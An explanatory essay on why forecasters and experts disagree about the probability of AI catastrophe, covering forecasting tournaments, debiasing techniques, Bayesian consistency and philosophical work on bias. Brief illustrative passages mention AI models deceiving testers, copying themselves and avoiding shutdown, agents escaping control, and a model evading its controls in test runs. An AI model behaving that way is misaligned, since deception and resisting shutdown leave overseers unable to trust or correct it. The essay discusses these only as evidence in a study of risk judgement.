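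After months of debate, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Few people had changed their minds, despite payments for persuading others. Differences in information should shrink when people share what they know, so this suggests that they were not the main cause of the disagreement.

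This doesn't show that loyalty was the cause. Participants spent the first round of discussion among people like themselves, which could have strengthened any group identity. But superforecasters and experts could also have started with very different priors and, like Carla and Dev, stayed far apart even though they interpreted the same evidence in the same way.

The institute then organised an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks in 2023, they read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind.

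| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The researchers considered whether participants had made too little effort or had failed to understand the other side, and found moderate evidence against both. They also asked participants to predict events up to 2030, in case the groups disagreed because they expected different things from the next few years. Differences in these predictions explained little of the disagreement. One of the questions expected to narrow it most was whether independent testers would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

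The groups differed more in their long-term expectations and in which claim they thought needed proof, and these differences in worldview act like different priors. Many sceptics considered human extinction an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and expected society to change slowly and respond to problems as they appeared. Many of the concerned thought that building something more capable than humans was dangerous by default, and that the burden of proof therefore lay with those who expected it to turn out well.

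The groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. This counts against the idea that sceptics were defending a group position, because someone who wanted above all to look unlike a "doomer" would be unlikely to give a figure as high as 30%. The question covered more outcomes than extinction, which may have made a high number easier to accept, but the answers still suggest that the two sides disagreed largely about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong.

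The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how common these worldviews are. It also can't rule out loyalty as an explanation for the disagreement. A concerned expert who lowered her estimate to 1% would have had to explain this to colleagues who have devoted their careers to AI risk, and a superforecaster who raised his to 20% might have lost his reputation for sober judgement.

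### Are some people pessimistic about everything?

Experts could disagree about AI risk because of differences in temperament that have little to do with AI. Clancy, an economist who used the tournament's results to study the dangers of faster science, observes that the people who fear AI most also give higher probabilities to catastrophes that seem unrelated to it. If a forecaster gives high estimates of the risks from AI, nuclear war and natural disease, the simplest explanation may be that she expects bad outcomes in general.

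The tournament's disease forecasts show a similar difference between the two groups. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, a disease would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. For an engineered disease, the median was 4% among superforecasters and 10% among experts. For a natural one, it was about 4% and 8%. People can expect more natural pandemics without believing anything about AI, so arguments about AI can't be the whole reason experts gave higher numbers.

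But a general pessimist should see more danger everywhere, and the experts did not. The experts and superforecasters gave almost the same median estimate, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions. Scientists can use records of past impacts to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, which leaves little room for temperament or anything else to affect the answer. The groups were far apart where such records are missing. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction from new biological dangers 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do.

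People can also have good reasons to fear several catastrophes at once, because some that seem unrelated are linked. Clancy himself describes how AI might help terrorists design viruses by teaching them skills that few people now have, though he also considers that advanced AI might remove the threat of biological weapons. A forecaster who expects AI to become powerful soon and to spread such skills should raise her estimate for engineered pandemics too. Someone who thinks governments are bad at preventing disasters should raise her estimates for nearly all of them.

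Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' lower estimates, but presents this as his own interpretation. He considers the tournament's forecasts the best available, though not necessarily correct, and points out that there is little evidence about how much harm technologies not yet invented might do. The link between fears of different risks also doesn't show which group is nearer the truth, because it could arise if pessimists overestimate every risk or if optimists underestimate every risk.

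Comparing two people's estimates of several risks can show how much of their disagreement about AI general pessimism might explain. Suppose Iris's estimates for a natural pandemic, nuclear war and a severe famine are each twice Jon's, but she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and he puts it at 1%. If a gloomy temperament doubles all her estimates, it would account for a rise from 1% to 2%, and something specific to AI would have to explain the remaining tenfold difference. That could be her knowledge of AI, her assumptions about how machines behave, or loyalty to friends who work on AI safety.

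Group loyalty is the hardest of these motives to judge, because researchers have not tested it directly among AI experts. Thaler's method would suit such a test because it rules out different priors as an explanation. Experts from both camps could guess what share of AI systems had failed a particular safety test. Each would then see a message saying that the true share was greater or less than their guess, and the experimenter would check whether concerned experts trusted "greater" more and sceptics trusted "less" more. The experimenter could repeat the test on a subject where the camps have no position, such as how many bridges had failed an inspection. A concerned expert who trusted bad news about bridges just as readily would seem to be a pessimist, while one who trusted it only about AI would be more likely to be defending a position.

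## How can a forecast be checked for bias?

Thaler's method can reveal bias in a group, but a person can't use it to check her own p(doom). Examining her motives won't help much either, because on Kunda's account people don't notice when a wish has influenced their reasoning. She can still ask herself questions that she would answer differently if she were biased. To check other people's forecasts, she can look at how often they came true and how they changed over time.

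### Considering the opposite

Considering the opposite has the best experimental support of the methods for checking one's own judgement. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested it in two experiments, reported in *Considering the opposite*. In one, people with firm views on capital punishment read about studies with conflicting results on whether it deters murder. People in this situation tend to find faults mainly in the studies they disagree with. The researchers asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if the same method had produced the opposite result.

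The other experiment was about the questions people ask to find out whether a stranger is an extravert. People often choose questions that make almost anyone sound extraverted, such as how she would liven up a party. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than trying to be fair did. Lord and colleagues studied only about 150 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the result makes sense, because most people think they are already being fair, while considering the opposite gives them something specific to do.

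Later experiments had similar results. In Babcock and Loewenstein's lawsuit studies, students settled far more often after listing the weaknesses in their own case. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just heard. Experts' estimates shifted less when they listed arguments against the number. A forecaster who has just read that Hinton considers 10% "not unreasonable" could likewise list reasons why 10% might be too high, and reasons why it might be too low, before choosing her own figure.

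Suppose Olga puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, partly because a model deceived its testers in 3 of 100 runs of a safety test. To check for bias, she can imagine that the same laboratory had run the same test and found no deception. If she would then have objected that the test was unrealistic, she should ask why she didn't raise that objection to the real result, since the test is equally realistic in both cases. The two results need not be equally strong evidence, because three cases show that the model can deceive, while finding none in 100 runs would not rule out deception.

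Olga should then assume that 20% is far too high and write down the most likely reasons, and do the same assuming it is far too low. The method doesn't determine how much she should change her estimate, so she could overcorrect.

### Galef's tests and the reversal test

Julia Galef, a writer on reasoning, proposes five thought experiments in her 2021 book *The Scout Mindset*. The table applies them to AI.

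| Test | Question for a forecaster |
|---|---|
| Double standard | She distrusts warnings from companies that profit from fear. Does she also distrust reassurance from companies that profit from calm? |
| Outsider | What estimate would a newcomer give after reading everything she has read? |
| Conformity | If her colleagues all moved from 30% to 3%, would she follow them before hearing their reasons? |
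| Selective sceptic | How good would she think this study was if it supported the other side? |
| Status quo | If she didn't already work at an AI company, would she apply for the job today? |

No published experiment seems to have tested these five questions together. The selective sceptic test closely matches the instruction Lord and colleagues gave their participants, so their results support it. The others are plausible, but a motivated reasoner may imagine an outsider who agrees with her. The conformity test is also hard to interpret, because it can be reasonable to follow knowledgeable colleagues who have all changed their minds.

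The double standard test is similar to a habit recommended in *reversal tests in argument and debate*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there suggests asking, before you accept an argument, whether the same reasoning would persuade you if it supported the opposite conclusion. The commenter is partly distinguishing this habit from the original reversal test, which concerns changes to the status quo.

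Bostrom and Ord developed the original reversal test in *The Reversal Test* (2006) for debates about human enhancement. They were concerned about status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is how things already are. In one of their examples, a survey asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. Among customers with that less reliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service.

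The test is to ask someone who thinks it would be bad to increase something whether it would be good to decrease it. If she thinks both changes would be bad, she is claiming that the present level is about the best possible, and she should give a reason. For example, someone who opposes both slowing AI development and speeding it up thinks AI is advancing at roughly the ideal speed. That would be a surprising coincidence, because the speed depends on chip supplies, investors and competition, and nobody chose it for the good of humanity.

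She may still have a good answer. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often justify the status quo, in a passage quoted in LessWrong's entry *reversal test*. For instance, laws and companies may have adapted to the current speed, which would make any sudden change disruptive. The test also doesn't apply to people who want a change in one direction, such as those who want to slow AI down.

Bostrom and Ord cite good evidence that status quo bias exists, but not that their test corrects it. The test also applies to policies, not probabilities. A forecaster who rejects both 1% and 25% in favour of 5% has no coincidence to explain, because choosing an estimate means rejecting those above and below it.

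### Deciding in advance what would change the estimate

A forecaster can also write down what evidence would change her mind before she sees it, which makes it harder to reinterpret the evidence afterwards. Olga might ask whether independent testers will find, by the end of 2028, an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. She thinks the chance is 40% if a catastrophe is coming and 20% if it isn't.

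Her overall probability of the finding is therefore 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 40 ÷ 20 = 2, and her estimate should rise from 20% to about 33%. If it doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, and her estimate should fall to about 16%. She should write down both new estimates. Many people would raise their estimate after bad news but forget to lower it when the bad news didn't come, so they would become more worried over time whatever happened.

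The best evidence that writing down a test in advance helps comes from medical research. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American heart trials published before 2000 had found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things also changed over those years, such as the quality of the existing treatments that new ones had to beat. The study also measured what scientists reported, which may differ from what they believed. A private note is easier to ignore than a public register, so a forecaster would do better to give a copy to someone who disagrees with her.

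### Expecting a baby to change the forecast

Olga, whose estimate is still 20%, is pregnant and predicts that she will say 30% once the baby is born. She doesn't expect the birth to teach her anything about AI. She cannot consistently trust both figures, because a forecaster's estimate today should equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Today's figure should already include any evidence she is certain to see. If Olga is sure that she will say 30%, that average is 30%, so she should either say 30% now or plan to distrust her later figure.

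The rule allows her estimate to change when she learns something. If a major safety test were due in the same month, she might give equal chances to a bad result that would take her to 30% and a good one that would take her to 10%. The average would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%, which matches her current estimate. The rule also limits how confidently she can expect a rise. Even if her estimate would otherwise fall to zero, the chance of it reaching 30% can be at most two in three, because ⅔ × 30% = 20%.

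The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this rule to people who dismiss the danger of AI. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should think there is less than a 50% chance that she will ever raise her estimate to 2%, and less than a 10% chance that she will ever raise it to 10%. He noticed that many people became much more worried whenever a better model came out, though they could have predicted that models would improve.

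A rise can still be more likely than a fall. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that very capable AI will arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it does, so her overall estimate is 20%. She will probably see this AI arrive and raise her estimate to 25%, but there is a one-in-five chance that it won't arrive and she will lower it to zero. The likely small rise and the unlikely large fall cancel out on average. Olga's baby is different because no possible fall balances the rise.

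Olga's prediction may be about her stakes. Suppose she puts the probability of a catastrophe at 20%, and would lose 200 units in one now but 300 once she has a child. A safety rule that removes 20% of the risk is worth 0.20 × 0.20 × 200 = 8 units to her now. After the birth it will be worth 0.20 × 0.20 × 300 = 12 units, although her probability hasn't changed. Raising the probability to 30% and leaving the loss at 200 also gives 12 units. So by "30%" she may mean that she would give up more for the rule. If she changes both numbers, the rule seems to be worth 18 units because she has counted her stakes twice, as Ben did.

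She can check this explanation by asking what a childless colleague with the same information should say. If her answer is 20%, the extra 10 points don't come from anything she knows about AI. She can also ask whether the birth will change her forecast of what the independent testers will find by the end of 2028. If it won't, she probably doesn't expect to learn anything about what AI systems can do from becoming a mother.

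But 30% could also be the better estimate. Carlsmith writes that AI risk felt unreal to him for years, even though he took the arguments seriously, and that he now gives this feeling less weight. Olga may have settled on 20% because she has avoided picturing a catastrophe, and a baby may make that harder to avoid. In that case she should raise her estimate before the birth. The consistency check shows that one of the two figures is wrong, but she has to go back to the evidence to find out which.

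### Checking forecasts against what happened

The simplest way to check someone else for bias is to calculate their signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome counts as 100% if the event happened and 0% if it didn't, so a 70% forecast has an error of −30 points if the event happened and +70 points if it didn't. The average over many questions shows whether their forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Forecasting tournaments usually score people by squared errors, which measure accuracy but don't show the direction of the mistakes.

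Pavel, for example, has forecast whether each of 40 AI accidents would happen. His average forecast was 35%, and 10 of them (25%) happened, so his average signed error is +10 points. With only 40 questions, chance alone would often produce an error of about 7 points, so this is weak evidence that he exaggerates. He would have to answer about 150 questions to give a good chance of detecting a true bias of 10 points, and more if a single event could settle several of them.

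The questions should cover good outcomes as well as bad ones. If Pavel overestimates the chance of accidents and underestimates the chance that models will pass safety tests, he is probably too pessimistic about AI. If he overestimates both, he may simply tend to give high probabilities.

Signed error can't show much about bias in p(doom) estimates, because people can score the estimates at the deadline only if humanity has survived. A forecast of 20% will then look 20 points too high, and a forecast of 0% will look exactly right, however large the risk really was.

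Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence. If the risk is spread evenly between now and 2100, someone who puts it at 20% should give the next ten years about a 97% chance of being safe, and someone who puts it at 1% should give them about a 99.9% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.97, so ten safe years should hardly change anyone's mind.

If Pavel has a record of exaggerating AI accidents, that is some reason to suspect that his p(doom) is too high as well. But subtracting 10 points from his p(doom) would be wrong, because he may be too gloomy about next year's chatbots and still be right about superintelligence. In the study that followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-term forecasts also explained little of the disagreement about extinction.

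### Changing one's mind too often

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a test that doesn't require knowing the outcome. It relies on the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons are learning something, so on average they should also become more certain.

They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in the estimate and adding up the squares. For a consistent forecaster, the two are equal on average:

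expected total movement = expected fall in p(1 − p).

This follows from the rule that Olga broke. If p is today's estimate and q is the next one, the average of q must equal p, so the average of (q − p)² equals the average of q² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty, which is p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q), equals the same amount. For example, if a forecaster at 20% is equally likely to move to 40% or to 0%, the movement will be 0.2² = 0.04 either way. Her uncertainty is 0.16 now and will be either 0.24 or 0, which averages 0.12, so the expected fall is also 0.04.

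Suppose Rina's p(doom) goes from 20% to 40%, back to 20%, up to 40% and back to 20% over two years. Each of the four changes contributes 0.04, so her total movement is 0.16. Her uncertainty is 0.16 at both the start and the end, so she seems to have learned nothing despite changing her mind a great deal.

This doesn't prove that Rina is irrational, because the news may have alternated between alarming and reassuring. A consistent forecaster who starts at 20% and eventually learns the truth will make 0.16 of movement on average, so Rina's total is ordinary. By Augenblick and Rabin's simplest calculation, a single path would be suspicious at the usual 5% level only if its movement reached 3.2, which would take 80 swings as large as hers. A stricter calculation in the same paper reduces the number of swings to about 55.

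The test is much more useful for large groups. Among many consistent forecasters, some people's forecasts would move more than their uncertainty fell and others' would move less, but the differences should average out to roughly zero. Augenblick and Rabin examined 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half, especially if they forecast often, so excess movement seems to be a fairly stable habit.

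Nobody seems to have published a similar analysis of p(doom). One difficulty is that careless answers look like changes of mind. If someone's real estimate stays at 20% but she says whatever comes to mind between 10% and 30%, her answers will show a lot of movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that random errors could explain their result only if a forecaster who believed 50% typically gave answers about 13 points too high or too low. They consider errors that large implausible for geopolitical questions, but they are quite plausible for p(doom), since many people say they have no idea how to estimate it.

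The test also misses some kinds of bias. A forecaster who ignores all evidence and says 20% every year passes, because neither her estimate nor her uncertainty ever changes. The test can even miss a strong bias that everyone shares, because its effects can cancel out in the average. Suppose parenthood makes everyone raise their estimate by 10 points. A parent who goes from 20% to 30% moves by 0.01 while her uncertainty rises by 0.05, an excess of 0.06. A parent who goes from 80% to 90% also moves by 0.01, but his uncertainty falls by 0.07, a shortfall of 0.06. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average excess is zero.

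Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a drift in one direction, such as checking whether the average change in people's estimates is zero. But in the summer of 2026, news about escaped AI agents could have made thousands of unbiased people more worried at the same time. To separate the effect of parenthood from that of the news, researchers would have to compare new parents with people who lived through the same events without having a child.

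### A study of new parents

Such a study could start with several thousand childless adults between 25 and 40 and question them every six months for five years. It would have to start well before any pregnancy, because people in the German survey that Görlitz and Tamm used had already become more cautious two years before their first child was born. The researchers would match each participant who had a baby with one who didn't, of the same age and sex and with a similar education, income, relationship, use of AI and first p(doom). Both should also have been equally keen to have children at the start.

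Each interview would ask separately about probability, stakes and policy. The probability question, worded the same way every time, could ask for the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2050. For stakes, participants could say how much of their income they would give up to protect themselves and their families from such a catastrophe if it were otherwise certain. For policy, they could say whether they would support a specific licensing law. The researchers should ask about AI before mentioning children, since Eibach and Mock found that reminding parents of their role can raise their estimates of danger.

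The main result would be the change among new parents minus the change among the matched participants. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Average p(doom) | Before the birth | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New parents | 20% | 27% | +7 points |
| Matched childless participants | 20% | 24% | +4 points |

The news would probably account for the 4 points by which both groups rose, leaving 3 points for parenthood. If parents' stakes and support for the law rose but their probability estimates changed no more than the other group's, having a child would have affected their policy views without distorting their forecasts. If their estimates also rose more than the other group's, the researchers would need to check whether the parents had learned more about AI or only become more vigilant. Asking about an unrelated danger, such as a bridge collapse, would help distinguish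 the two.

The study would need many participants, because people's estimates of AI risk vary so much. For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²,

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the difference the researchers want to detect. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If the standard deviation is 25 points and the difference is 5 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 25 = 392, or about 400 people per group. Detecting the 3-point difference in the table would take almost 1,100 per group.

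Questioning the same people twice can reduce the number of people needed, because comparing each person's change in answer removes lasting differences between people. If the correlation between first and second answers were 0.7, about 235 people per group would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. If it were below 0.5, comparing changes would require more people than comparing only the second answers.

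Recruiting enough future parents would be the main expense. If one in ten participants had a first child during the study, the researchers would need 4,000 people to observe 400 births, and more to allow for dropouts. They could save money by recruiting couples who were already trying for a baby, but would then miss any change that came earlier.

Even careful matching can't guarantee that the groups differ only in parenthood. A woman may decide to have a child because she has become less afraid of AI since the first interview. Comparing couples whose first IVF attempt succeeds with couples whose first attempt fails would largely remove the effect of choice, because success depends mostly on biology and luck after adjusting for age and health. Economists have already used this method to study how children affect women's earnings. But failed treatment causes grief, which might itself change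 how people see the future, and couples who need IVF aren't typical of all parents.

### Bets and retirement savings

Some critics think people's behaviour reveals more about their beliefs than their forecasts do. The psychologist Paul Bloom has described a computer scientist who told a festival audience that AI had a 99% chance of wiping out humanity within about ten years. When Bloom later asked whether he was saving for retirement, the scientist avoided the question. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have often challenged people who predict doom to bet on it.

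An ordinary bet can't show how likely someone thinks human extinction is, because nobody would be alive to pay or collect the winnings. A ticket that pays £100 if humanity dies out is worthless to a buyer whether she puts the risk at 1% or 99%. For the same reason, a betting market's price for extinction would be a very poor measure of how likely traders thought it was.

One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. In 2017 Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, who promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still existed at the start of 2030. The bet is in effect a loan that Yudkowsky repays only if humanity survives. If he valued money in 2030 as much as money in 2017, the loan would be a good deal for him only if he thought the chance of extinction was above 50%. But a debt that doubles in 13 years carries interest of about 5.5% a year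 above inflation, and someone happy to borrow at that rate should accept even if he thinks the risk is zero. We therefore can't infer much about a borrower's forecast from the bet unless we know how much he wants cash now. He might also accept a stake as small as $100 for publicity.

Bets on earlier events avoid this problem. Olga could bet with a sceptic on what independent testers will find AI able to do by the end of 2028, and the winner could collect. That would show whether she takes her forecast of AI's abilities seriously, though not whether she believes her 20% estimate.

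Retirement saving is weaker evidence of what someone believes about AI risk than it seems. If Olga puts £100 into a pension that grows by 4% a year after inflation, it will be worth about £324 in 30 years. With a 20% chance of a catastrophe before then, the expected value is £259, as if the pension grew by about 3.2% a year. Few people would stop saving because of that difference, especially if they get tax relief or their employer adds money. For someone who puts the risk at 99%, the expected value is about £3. If the computer scientist is still paying into a pension, that counts against his figure, although he may have signed up years ago and not thought about it since.

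People who work on AI risk make different choices about saving for retirement. In one online account, a safety researcher said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension. Others in the discussion were still saving, and one pointed out that people will need the money if the world carries on much as before. They may disagree about how likely that is, or some may care less about their old age.

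Carlsmith recommends that people who don't act on their stated beliefs stop and ask why. But he doesn't think such a mismatch is strong evidence that the belief is false. Many people, for example, live as though they will never die, even though everyone knows otherwise. Behaviour also depends on the stakes, not just on probability. If Olga raises her p(doom) from 20% to 30% after the birth, she may save more than before, because there is still a 70% chance that her child will need the money.

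## When does the cause of a belief count against it?

Sonia, who has a two-year-old son, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Viktor, who develops software at an AI company and owns shares in it, puts it at 1%. He tells her that her estimate is high only because she is a mother, and she replies that his is low only because of his shares. Both accusations could be correct. Even if a study showed that motherhood had raised her estimate and his shares had lowered his, it wouldn't follow that the risk is below 20% or above 1%. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, would follow.

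### Lewis and the genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating the origin of a belief as if it settled whether the belief is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. A dream is poor evidence about a molecule, but experiments have shown that benzene is a ring.

The writer C. S. Lewis thought a related mistake was so common in his time that it needed a name. He used "Bulverism" to mean assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining his error, without showing that he is wrong. The name comes from an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, whose story Worldview Bulletin quotes. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that nobody needs to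 refute an opponent.

The father was right about triangles, as anyone can check with a ruler. Lewis argues, in a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reproduces, that critics have to prove an opponent wrong before they explain why he made the mistake. He imagines a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. Someone who suspects wishful thinking cannot find out whether the man is right by studying his psychology, and has to check the arithmetic. If the arithmetic is wrong, psychology may help explain the mistake.

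By this rule, Viktor should forget about Sonia's son and examine her reasons. She might point to AI agents that have escaped control, and he might answer that none of them could have resisted people for long. They can argue about that without mentioning children or shares. Lewis also thought Bulverists were unfair because they credit themselves with reasons and their opponents only with causes (quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017).

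The bank balance is an easier case than AI, however, because everyone agrees on how to add up. Nobody has a complete calculation of p(doom), and part of Sonia's 20% is a judgement she couldn't set out in steps. If the man in Lewis's example refused to show his accounts, it would be sensible to ask how good he usually is at arithmetic, and whether he was drunk when he did the sums.

### When an origin is a reason for doubt

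Saying "you believe that because…" isn't always a criticism. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of a man who believes his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory is both a cause of his belief and a good reason for it. Having a son is no reason for Sonia to think AI is dangerous, but it may have led her to read a report on escaped agents, and the report is a reason.

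*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a person's belief but doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. One of her examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers from Oxford tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

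The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought someone in this position need not worry. If Cohen had good reasons for his belief, he could count himself lucky that his education had led him to them. Vavova objects that this would allow people to ignore even the clearest signs of error. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though the hypnosis is not evidence about which city is the capital.

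White is more sceptical about the force of origins than Vavova is. As she presents his argument, it has roughly these steps:

1. If an irrelevant influence were enough to cast doubt on a belief, the reason would be that people need some independent assurance that their reasoning has led them to the truth.
2. Nobody can give such assurance for everything they believe, so this demand would undermine nearly all beliefs.
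3. People must therefore sometimes be entitled to trust their own reasoning without independent support.
4. What is left of Cohen's worry comes from the fact that well-informed people disagree with him, or would disagree with him.

On this view, Sonia should worry less about whether having a son influenced her estimate than about the many informed people who give lower ones. The same applies to Viktor, except that the people who disagree with him give higher estimates.

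Vavova replies that an influence can be troubling even when nobody disagrees. If a citizen found out that a dictator had brainwashed everyone in the country, their agreement would be no comfort. Similarly, if everyone dreaded extinction so much that they all underestimated the risk from AI, no disagreement would reveal the error, but evidence of the dread and its effects still could.

She uses an invented experiment to explain when an influence matters. Volunteers watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly people. One volunteer finds the data overwhelming evidence that they do, and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write to tell her that half the volunteers saw a version of the video with hidden cues, and that everyone who saw the cues found the data convincing. They won't tell her which version she saw.

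The volunteer can't reassure herself by thinking, "Pets do help, and I believe that they do, so I must have seen the ordinary video," because that assumes what is in doubt. The experimenter needn't worry. She might also have seen such cues somewhere, but she has no evidence that she did, while the volunteer knows the chance is one in two. Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it.

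This principle avoids the difficulty in White's second step because it doesn't require people to prove they are reliable before believing anything. They need to revise a belief only when they have evidence of error. This means that people in similar positions may have to respond differently. Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good places to learn philosophy, so he had reason to think the error could be his. If he had known that Harvard students were more easily swayed by a charismatic professor, he could have kept his view.

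For Sonia, the principle asks for evidence that parenthood leads people to misjudge AI risk. She has some, but it is weak and points in more than one direction. Reminding parents of their role made them see greater risks in Eibach and Mock's experiments, but having a child hardly changed people's beliefs about climate change, and fear can also lead to denial. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that vigilance has raised her estimate from 10% and that denial has lowered it from 30%. Her corrected estimate is then

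0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

She should be less sure of her figure, but she has no reason to change it. As Vavova points out, people generally can't correct for an influence unless they know how it has affected them.

Viktor has clearer evidence about the direction of his possible bias. In experiments, people who were randomly assigned a side in a lawsuit or a debate shifted their beliefs about the facts towards that side. If Viktor's job involves telling customers all day that AI is safe, he has an independent reason to suspect that his estimate of 1% is too low. If he thinks there is an even chance that his job has pulled it down from 3%, he should raise it to 2%, which is still a long way from Sonia's. He has less reason to suspect his job if he already put the risk at 1% as a student, before he had a job or shares to protect.

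### What it takes to debunk someone else

Viktor is more interested in Sonia's bias than in his own. He discounts what she says by attributing a bias to her, which Ballantyne (2015) calls "debunking" in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*. The attribution needs support, and Ballantyne considers four ways to provide it. The table applies them to Sonia.

| Strategy | What Viktor has to establish | Main difficulty |
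|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic dismissal | He is right, so she is wrong, and neither missing evidence, lack of ability nor a slip explains her mistake | Anyone could dismiss any critic in this way, however expert |
| Unresponsiveness to compelling evidence | The evidence requires a low estimate, she has that evidence, and bias best explains why she gives a high one | The evidence about AI catastrophe is not that strong |
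| Attributing a biasing factor | Parenthood tends to bias such estimates, she is a parent, and he knows of nothing that counteracts the bias | He needs evidence of the tendency, and has to have looked for what might counteract it |
| Self-exculpation | He is unbiased, and one of them has made a mistake because of bias | He can't tell that he is unbiased by examining his own thoughts |

Dogmatic dismissal is Bulverism with its premises stated. Ballantyne rejects it because it would let people keep their views whenever somebody disagrees. He accepts that the evidence is sometimes strong enough for the next strategy, as it is against people who think the Earth is flat. But he thinks it isn't strong enough in most disagreements that people care about.

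Discounting a belief because of a biasing factor works well in simple cases. Ballantyne borrows the example of a school music contest where a man in the audience insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten. The man is Aksel's father, so the person next to him can reasonably ignore his opinion. But if the father also judges such contests for a living and has trained himself not to favour his own students, the person next to him can no longer assume that he is biased. Ballantyne calls this kind of background an "enlightening" factor. Sonia might have one too, if she assesses the safety of chemical plants for a living and is used to estimating risks that frighten her.

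People are poor at noticing such factors in their opponents because they are looking for signs of bias instead. Ballantyne therefore also requires the critic to have searched adequately for these factors. He also doubts that everyday theories of bias are accurate. In some experiments, people cynically expected others to be more biased than they turned out to be. Viktor's theory that mothers exaggerate danger, for example, sounds plausible, but he has probably never checked it. Sonia's theory about shareholders has more support because of the experiments on assigned roles.

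Self-exculpation fails for a different reason. Viktor would feel that he had weighed everything fairly even if he were biased, so the feeling is weak evidence that he did. Ballantyne compares a person who feels unbiased to a pilot flying a small aircraft at high altitude. Lack of oxygen can impair her judgement while her thinking seems clear to her, so rechecking her fuel calculations won't help, and she needs an instrument that measures the oxygen.

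Ballantyne concludes that people can debunk their critics less often than they would like, and so should hold their controversial views with less confidence. *Bias Defended*, by contrast, maintains that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to resist the sceptical pressure of disagreement. That may be true, but it is of limited use to Sonia and Viktor, because they don't know which of them is unbiased.

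### Arguments and testimony

Much of this difficulty disappears when people give arguments instead of conclusions. Suppose Viktor says AI is becoming safer because his company's previous model tried to evade its controls in 40 of 1,000 test runs and the new one did so in only 2. Sonia can ask whether the new model recognised that it was in a test, and whether 2 in 1,000 is a low enough rate for a system that people use millions of times a day. The answers don't depend on Viktor's shares or on whether he has children, so neither makes his argument better or worse.

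His motives still matter for two reasons. Sonia has to take his word for the figures until someone outside the company repeats the test, and he may have left out five other tests in which the new model did worse. Ballantyne makes a similar point about courts. A wise juror knows that lawyers look for experts who favour their side, and may discount the experts' evidence for that reason even if each expert is sincere. Facts chosen to support one side can mislead a reader even if she checks that each one is true, so Sonia should also look for what he left out.

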